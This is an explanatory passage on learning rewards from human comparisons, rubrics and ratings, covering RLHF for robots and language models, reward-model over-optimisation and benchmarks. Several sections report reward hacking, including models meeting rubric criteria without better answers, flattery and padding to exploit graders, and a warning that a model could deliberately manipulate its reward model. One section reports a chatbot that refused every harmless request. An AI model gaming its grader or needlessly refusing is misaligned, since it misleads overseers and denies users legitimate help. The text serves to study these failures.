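| Plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best F1, but F1 weights the two kinds of mistake equally. A developer who considers a dangerous answer far worse than a needless refusal might choose the chatbot trained on human judgements. The first column also appears to include answers to harmless requests. Only 70 of the 353 requests called for a firm refusal, so the 2.7% of answers with forbidden content could be up to 14% of the answers to those 70.

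The project also shows that comparisons can fail to convey the rule they are based on. The first chatbot trained on human safety judgements refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators knew that refusing a harmless request was wrong, but only a third of their data for such requests included a refusal as a bad example. Refusals were therefore three times as common among the good examples as among the bad ones. By the log-ratio formula, a network that ignored the request would give refusals a score of about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and other answers a lower average score. This imbalance was enough to cause the failure even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. Mu and colleagues fixed it by adding a refusal as a bad example for every harmless request, and the table shows the corrected version. Their rule-based system avoids the problem because it penalises needless refusals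 directly during training.

They expect rules to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. A developer could still combine the two methods by using a rule to forbid slang and using human comparisons to judge whether the essay is coherent.

### Rules written for each question

One set of rules cannot describe a good answer to every question. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics, lists of criteria written for a single question, usually by a language model. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks with no checkable answer. They can also help when the answer is checkable, for example by penalising faulty steps in a mathematical solution that reaches the right result.

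*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to turn such criteria into pairs. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a language model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. A language model then scored two new answers on every item, with help where possible from a program that could check details such as the number of commas. The answer with the higher weighted average won. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item, and trained a model directly on those pairs.

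The trained model improved on all five of the paper's tests. Its score on InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with a leading reward model instead raised the score to 82.0% but made the model worse at following precise formatting instructions. That reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Checklists seem most clearly better when the instruction itself states the requirements.

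Other systems use the rubric score directly as the reward, without making pairs. In the version by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, with a reference answer as a guide. A second model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

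Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, gets the same score. The formula therefore lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting lower-weighted ones, although the label "essential" suggests that missing it would rule the answer out.

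In another version, a language model received the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall grade from 1 to 10. This worked better than the fixed weights, perhaps because a judge can take account of how the criteria interact. The researchers tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with an overall grade and no rubric gave a score of 23.9%. Rubrics written by a model raised the score to 32.0% without a reference answer and 35.9% with one, while the physicians' rubrics raised it to 34.8%. A model with a good reference answer could therefore write criteria about as useful for training as the physicians'. But the test also scored answers against physicians' criteria, so it could not measure qualities that the physicians had left out.

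### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

Training can raise a rubric score without making the answers better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader were rejected by all three of a set of stronger models. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

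In about a third of the errors, a criterion required two things and the grader accepted an answer with only one. In others, the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the general topic as enough. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of much the same kinds.

A better grader cannot supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Even when the strong grader was used in training, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the judges were language models, so the result does not establish what medical experts would prefer. Still, it is what we would expect if much of an expert's standard is tacit, since a criterion for how much an answer should leave out is harder to write than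 one that requires it to mention a symptom.

The checklist researchers had a similar problem when their model began to produce an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without padding, and gave it the maximum weight. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as typical ways models exploit graders. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. With either method, people still need to find out what a rubric omits.

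### Recovering rules from comparisons

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and look for written rules that explain a set of comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model receives a pair of texts and the judge's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for every pair.
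2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to all the pairs and decides which text it favours, or that it is not relevant.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or that predict the judges' choices poorly, and ranks the others by correct predictions minus wrong ones.

The researchers tested the resulting list by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model's choices matched the original judges' on new pairs. On ordinary human preferences the list made little difference, because the model already had similar preferences. The researchers therefore reversed all the human choices, so that the answer the judges had rejected counted as the winner. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list derived from only 65 pairs. The rules therefore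 contained information about the comparisons, but the model still got about a third of them wrong.

The method can reveal preferences that nobody intended to teach. In one dataset, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to 12% of pairs and matched the human choice in 73% of those. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer applied to nearly every pair and matched the human choice 57% of the time. A developer might want to correct for length before training a reward model on these data.

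A rule that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. For example, people may prefer long answers because those answers contain more useful information. Several different lists of rules may also fit the same data equally well. Findeis and colleagues also note that a short list must leave out much of what influenced the choices, and that an ordinary reward model may be better when accuracy matters most.

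Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, looked for readable rules in chemists' judgements. Three chemists rated 150 molecules designed by computer to act on the brain protein DRD2. The researchers converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, so their model learned from judgements of single molecules rather than comparisons of pairs. It scored each molecule as a weighted sum of ten named properties, such as molecular weight, ease of synthesis and predicted activity on DRD2. A statistical assumption pushed most of each chemist's weights towards zero, leaving a short list of properties that seemed to matter to that chemist.

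The weights broadly matched the chemists' own explanations. A chemist who had rejected odd-looking structures gave weight to known structural faults, while another who cared about synthesis gave weight to how easy a molecule was to make. Predicted activity had a large weight for all three, which is not surprising because the screen showed it beside each molecule. The three chemists were also co-authors, and the researchers fitted the model to all the data without keeping any for testing.

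Agreement with the chemists' explanations is also a doubtful test, because Kutchukian and colleagues had found such explanations were a poor guide to chemists' choices. Molecular weight had considerable importance in a more flexible model fitted to the same ratings, although the chemists had not emphasised it. Nahal and colleagues treat this as a departure from the chemists' reasoning, but molecular weight could equally have influenced the chemists without their noticing, as molecular size did in the earlier study. Testing each model on new molecules would help show which better describes the chemists' choices.

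## Learning a reward function from choices between video clips

Some skills are easy to recognise but hard to describe or demonstrate. Most people can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that scores every moment of the movement, and nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. An algorithm learned a reward function from these choices, and the robot practised until it scored highly on that function.

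Designers usually write a robot's reward function by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker whose reward combines staying up, moving forward and a penalty for effort. If the formula leaves out something the designers care about, the robot can earn a high reward by behaving in ways they don't want. A person could instead reward the robot directly, but training may take thousands of hours of practice. With a learned reward function, the person has to judge less than 1% of what the robot does.

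Other researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the behaviour and the reward, which let the method handle robots with many joints and video games seen only as images. Developers later applied the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the approach became best known through the release of ChatGPT.

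### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent, which is the program that controls the robot or plays the game, acts. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward function predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that they can't tell.
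3. The system refits the reward function to the comparisons. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person could not judge.

The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the person keeps seeing new kinds of clips. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward function captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. A person who is still comparing clips during training can see these rallies and judge them worse than other clips. MolSkill's molecule generator had a similar problem when it moved beyond the molecules that chemists had judged.

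### From a choice to a reward for each step

The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore add up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry model:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

Here k is the number of steps in a clip. Suppose that the reward function assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three steps of one clip, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to those of another. The totals are 1.6 and 0.6, so the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The person's choice doesn't show which moment made a clip better. The network has to learn this from many clips, for instance because the person keeps choosing those in which the robot turns over in the air.

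People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is far better. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random:

P(person chooses clip 1) = 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

If the first clip's total is 5 points higher, the chance that the person picks it is 99.3% under the plain model and 94.4% under the adjusted one. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is 5.0 under the plain model and 2.9 under the adjusted one. The adjusted loss never exceeds 3.0, however large the gap, so one mistaken choice can't distort the reward function much.

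To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained three reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each network predict which clip the person would prefer, and showed the person the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. The Novartis researchers later used a similar measure of uncertainty to choose molecules. Christiano and colleagues call their own method crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

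### What people taught the agents

People took three to five seconds for an average comparison.

| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Up to about an hour each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours each | Mixed |
| Backflip | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
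| Running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | About an hour | Level for much of the time |

The first two rows use tasks with a known reward or score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. On most of the robot tasks, human comparisons were 50–100% as efficient as error-free comparisons computed from the true reward. Human comparisons did better than the computed ones on a task where a four-legged robot had to run, because the researchers had asked people to favour clips where it stood upright. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the differences between tasks.

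In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. The score rewards passing other cars, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, whereas people also favoured clips in which the agent was catching up to them.

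The robot tasks are a limited test of tacit knowledge, because the judges had written instructions. For one robot, they were told to favour the clip where it moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by how high it was. The last three rows of the table are closer to the intended use, since the researchers had no reward function for those skills. But the researchers made those comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching videos, so there is no independent measure of how well the agents learned.

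Clips were more useful than single frames. People needed some time to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, but beyond that the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

### Reward collected or decisions made

Summing the rewards assumes that people judge a clip by what the agent gains during it. They may instead judge how good the agent's decisions were, given what could follow, and this can lead them to prefer the clip with the lower sum.

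Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Two clips start from the same place, five moves from the destination. In clip A, the van drives two moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives two moves towards the destination.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
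| Value of the final position | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Reward plus final value | 42 | 45 |

Clip A has the higher reward, so under the first reading a person chooses it with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%. But most people would probably say that the van drives better in clip B. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, measure this with regret, the amount that an agent's decisions cost it compared with the best possible ones:

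regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

V is the value of a position if the agent plays perfectly from there, and R is the reward during the clip. The starting position is worth 50 − 5 = 45, so the regret is 3 for clip A and 0 for clip B. If people choose by regret, they choose clip A with probability σ(0 − 3) ≈ 5%.

This formula holds when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues compare each decision's expected result with that of the best alternative. A winning lottery ticket brings a large reward, but buying it still has positive regret if tickets lose money on average.

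Other readings lie between these two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a model in which people judge a clip by the reward during it plus the value of the final position. This gives the same choice as regret when both clips start in the same place, but otherwise it favours an agent that started near its goal. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that the judge can foresee how the agent they are watching would probably continue, which requires less knowledge than recognising perfect play.

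Christiano and colleagues encouraged the first reading by telling judges to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. The Enduro judges still seem to have looked ahead, since they favoured an agent that was catching up but had not yet passed anyone.

### Why the reading matters

If people choose by regret but the developer fits summed rewards, the learned function will not be the true reward. In the example, it would give 0 to each move towards the destination, and −2 and −1 to the two moves of the detour, including the one that picks up the coin. Each number measures how much worse the move is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake. If the fit were exact, an agent could drive perfectly by choosing the highest-scoring move at each step, without planning ahead.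 But each score also includes what is expected to follow the move, so the function does not separately show how much a coin is worth.

The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores also becomes a problem when rewards are summed. Adding 2 points to every move in the van game raises the total of both two-move clips by 4, so the predicted choice stays the same. But the van now gains a point for each move instead of losing one, so it can collect more by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. The constant is harmless if every run is the same length. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did this mainly because an ending can reveal the goal.

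Regret does not have this weakness, because a change that makes driving in circles the best plan also changes which clips have low regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. But computing regret requires working out the best behaviour for every reward function the algorithm considers, so in practice they approximate regret. The method also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

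### How people judge clips

To test whether regret or summed reward fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues taught people a version of the van game, including what everything was worth, and asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

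When the researchers learned a reward function from about 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more choices both always did. The researchers had collected some of the clips to help the summed-reward model. Without those clips, that model produced worse driving than moving the van at random.

Developers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same game to test three ways of doing this:

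- **Showing the number.** Some people saw each clip's summed reward, and others saw its regret. Both groups' choices moved towards the number they saw, though nobody had told them to use it. This would not work in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward.
- **Training the judge.** People who learned to calculate one of the two numbers then followed it more closely. When they moved on to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the others.
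- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect compared with "Which path do you prefer?"

Without any intervention, people's choices were already closer to regret, which may be why it was harder to push them further in that direction. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they could easily have missed small effects.

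Training people to judge clips by summed reward made their choices fit the summed-reward model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model not fully determining the reward. Rewording the question is easy and usually improved the learned reward functions, even where it changed people's choices only slightly.

### Rating one clip at a time

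Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead had people rate clips one at a time, partly because a comparison can't show that both clips are bad.

Their model adds up the predicted rewards in a clip and rescales the totals so that the worst rated clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. With two grades, the formula simplifies to the cut-point model used for eye disease:

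P(good) = σ(k(R − c))

R is now the rescaled total, c is the cut-point, and k controls how consistent the judge is. If c is 0.5 and k is 10, a clip with a total of 0.7 has an 88% chance of the grade "good". The algorithm sets the cut-point to match the share of clips the judge calls good. If the judge calls 30 of 100 clips good, the cut-point goes just below the 30 highest predicted totals.

White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people who had no experience of the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, to train the same kind of simulated robot. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and found ratings less demanding. On the two tasks with a known reward, the robots trained on ratings did about as well as or better than those trained on comparisons.

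For someone planning a project, this is a fairer test than the retinopathy experiments because it gives both methods the same amount of human time. It is small, though, with six or seven people per task. Ratings did consistently better among the three best participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were chosen by their results.

A two-grade scale also gives the algorithm less information as the agent improves, because the person may rate nearly every clip good. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight grades, and three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to teach the broad goal quickly, then using comparisons to refine it.

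### AI judges for robots

Since these experiments, researchers have increasingly replaced the person with a vision-language model, which can take images and text as input. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such models to rate single clips. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one to compare pairs, and fit the reward with the same summed formula as Christiano and colleagues.

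With a prompt from earlier work, the judge often favoured whichever clip came second and mixed up details from the two clips. Wu and colleagues now have the model describe each clip separately before comparing them, and let it decline to answer when it sees no clear difference. This gives better labels, but each refusal wastes an expensive query. Their system therefore learns to predict whether the judge will answer, and ranks possible pairs by

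chance of an answer × information expected from the answer

A pair with a 20% chance of an answer then ranks below one that would be half as informative but has a 90% chance.

A robot moving at random also rarely does anything worth comparing. Wu and colleagues have the vision-language model write a rough reward function first, based on measurements such as the distance between the gripper and a drawer handle. The robot practises with this function until it stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons.

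On six simulated tasks, the robots succeeded 88.2% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier method with an AI judge. Most of the gain came from opening a drawer, where success rose from 11.3% to 87.0%, and pressing a button, where it rose from 12.9% to 58.2%. On three of the other four tasks, the earlier method did nearly as well. The system also learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot. But the judge compares progress towards the goal, which is closer to value than to reward, so the summed formula may not model its choices correctly, a problem that can also arise with people's choices.

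An AI judge can also apply written rules. The prompt in *MAPL* (2026), a system for training robots to walk, gives accuracy in following a commanded speed three times the weight of accuracy in turning. The judge may consider the robot's gait only when speed and turning are both very close to their targets. A program could measure these directly, so the judge seems most useful for the gait, which is harder to put into a formula.

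Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, built a reward model meant to work for many robots and tasks, using more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. For a successful recording, they assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. This doesn't work for failures, where a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and start again, so the researchers use comparisons. They create these without human judges, in three ways:

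- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- A recording of the requested task beats a recording of another task.
- A recording played forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Like other comparisons made from pass-fail rules, these don't show which of two successful attempts was more graceful. Unlike Tesauro's paired network, the model takes in both videos together and predicts the winner directly, so the comparisons influence its progress score only through the parts of the network that the two predictions share. Even so, the comparisons helped the model tell successes from failures when the researchers trained it only on successful recordings. With failures included in the training data, it was 32% better at this than the best earlier models, and robots trained with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often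 as with the best alternative in each type of test.

General-purpose models are less reliable judges of robots. *RoboReward* (January 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots, with labels that people had checked. The most accurate was a fairly small model that the researchers had trained specifically to score robots. Leading general models did well with some robots and scenes and badly with others, though newer models may do better. In simulation and on real robots, more accurate reward models trained robots better, and even small reward errors could noticeably reduce what a robot learned.

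## Reward models for language models

A reward model for text has the same design as Tesauro's backgammon network. Developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Given a question and an answer, this number is the answer's score. Developers train the model on pairs of answers to the same question by reducing the Bradley–Terry loss. The language model already represents much about tone, topic and facts, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which of these features people favour.

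### Choosing between summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early large test, which used summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

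Researchers at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons from paid labellers. In an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time they gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error.

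People preferred summaries from the model trained on comparisons to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. Summaries from the largest model trained on comparisons were preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length, which had added about 5 percentage points.

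The reward model was sensitive to small changes in meaning. When people made minimal edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. But the model favored longer summaries more than people did. When the improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

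### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI then applied the method to a much wider range of requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain at least 198,000 comparisons, and the contractors had to read each prompt only once.

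The 36 pairs from one ranking are not 36 independent judgements. Each answer appears in eight of them, so if a labeller misjudges one answer, up to eight pairs are wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model could adjust its weights to the same answer eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, which means that it learned the particular answers instead of what made them good. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses:

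loss for one ranking = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × sum over its pairs of log σ(s(better) − s(worse))

The model now scores each of the nine answers once and is updated once per ranking, which also takes much less computation. Averaging gives each ranking the same weight, however many answers it contains.

Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models did about as well, predicting the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 69.6% for labellers whose choices were not in the training data.

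Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Most of these labellers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

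### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christiano and colleagues had trained robots in much the same way, but with language models the reward comes only at the end of an answer. The algorithm therefore also trains a value function, which estimates the finished answer's score from the part written so far.

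Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = s(answer) − β log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training.

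Training also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, such as translation from French. A stronger penalty did not fully restore these skills, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the decline.

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model. With the penalty above, the best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to p_start × e^(s/β). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rearrange this to express the score through the probabilities:

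s(answer) = β log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + a constant for the question

The constant cancels when developers compare two answers to the same question, so they can put this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become four times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other. It then gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(0.1 × ln 8) ≈ 55%, and further training would widen the gap between the two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

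### How over-optimisation develops

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of too much optimization by training models against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, then asking people to judge the summaries. As the penalties weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the weakest penalties, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

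Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a large reward model in place of people and treats its scores as the true ones. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which takes n answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

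They measured drift by the KL divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_start) over the new model's answers. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the drift, the gain in true score closely followed

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, picking the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.90, the best of 100 by 1.18 and the best of 1,000 by 1.25, but the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. The learned score keeps rising because the highest score in a larger sample is, on average, higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

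Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training because its initial answers were better, but its true score peaked at almost the same drift.

The curves show how well a small reward model approximates a large one. They leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as a labeller's preference for an answer that only looks correct. The human judgements of the summaries include some of that mismatch and show the same rise and fall.

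### Why the true score falls

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to be ones whose noise happened to raise their score. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, though still better than one that scores 3. Choosing answers with higher learned scores therefore improves the true score less than expected, but doesn't lower it.

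The true score falls only if the errors grow as the answers become less like those in the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Suppose labellers compared answers of 100 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer ones. The reward model may learn to add a point for every 100 words. This works within that range, but an answer padded to 2,000 words would score 17 points more than one of 300. Optimisation finds such answers because it searches only for high scores. The Novartis molecule generator exploited its score in the same way.

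A language model could also deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

### Remedies

The usual remedy is to limit the drift. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty on drift worked much like stopping training early. At any given amount of drift, the penalty raised the learned score but left the true score unchanged. The penalty can therefore prevent a fall in quality, but it did not help the model find better answers. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

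A developer who limits drift still has to choose the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the best limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and the allowed drift)

Allowing more drift than about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Under the formula, extra comparisons also have sharply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people, and they clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M. With the smallest reward model, the results did not distinguish √(log M) from log M. The experiments covered best-of-n and a mathematical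 approximation of reinforcement learning, but did not include training a language model.

Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, should also reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues predicted from their reinforcement learning formula that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × log k to the true score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction.

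Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. An answer that scores well because of one model's mistake will often get a low score from another. But models trained on similar data may all give long answers higher scores. One study that Aouad and colleagues cite concludes that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Larger reward models also seem harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes, each used to train the same kind of language model. Training with a reward model of 7 billion weights raised scores largely by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with one of 72 billion weights. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

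Developers can also penalise length directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a ready-made reward model and subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length. This corrects only the bias towards long answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct preference optimisation also over-optimises, and that its results follow nearly the same curve as those of reinforcement learning. In those experiments, correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward, such as capping it, because neither is enough alone.

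### Scores on benchmarks

Researchers first test candidate reward models on fixed sets of answers, because running a full training experiment for each one takes a lot of compute. The best-known test, RewardBench, uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Models that did well on the first version typically scored about 20 points lower on the second.

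The table gives some of the results, in per cent. "Focus" means recognising an answer that stays on topic. "Ties" uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring any one correct answer.

| | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
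|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion weights) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
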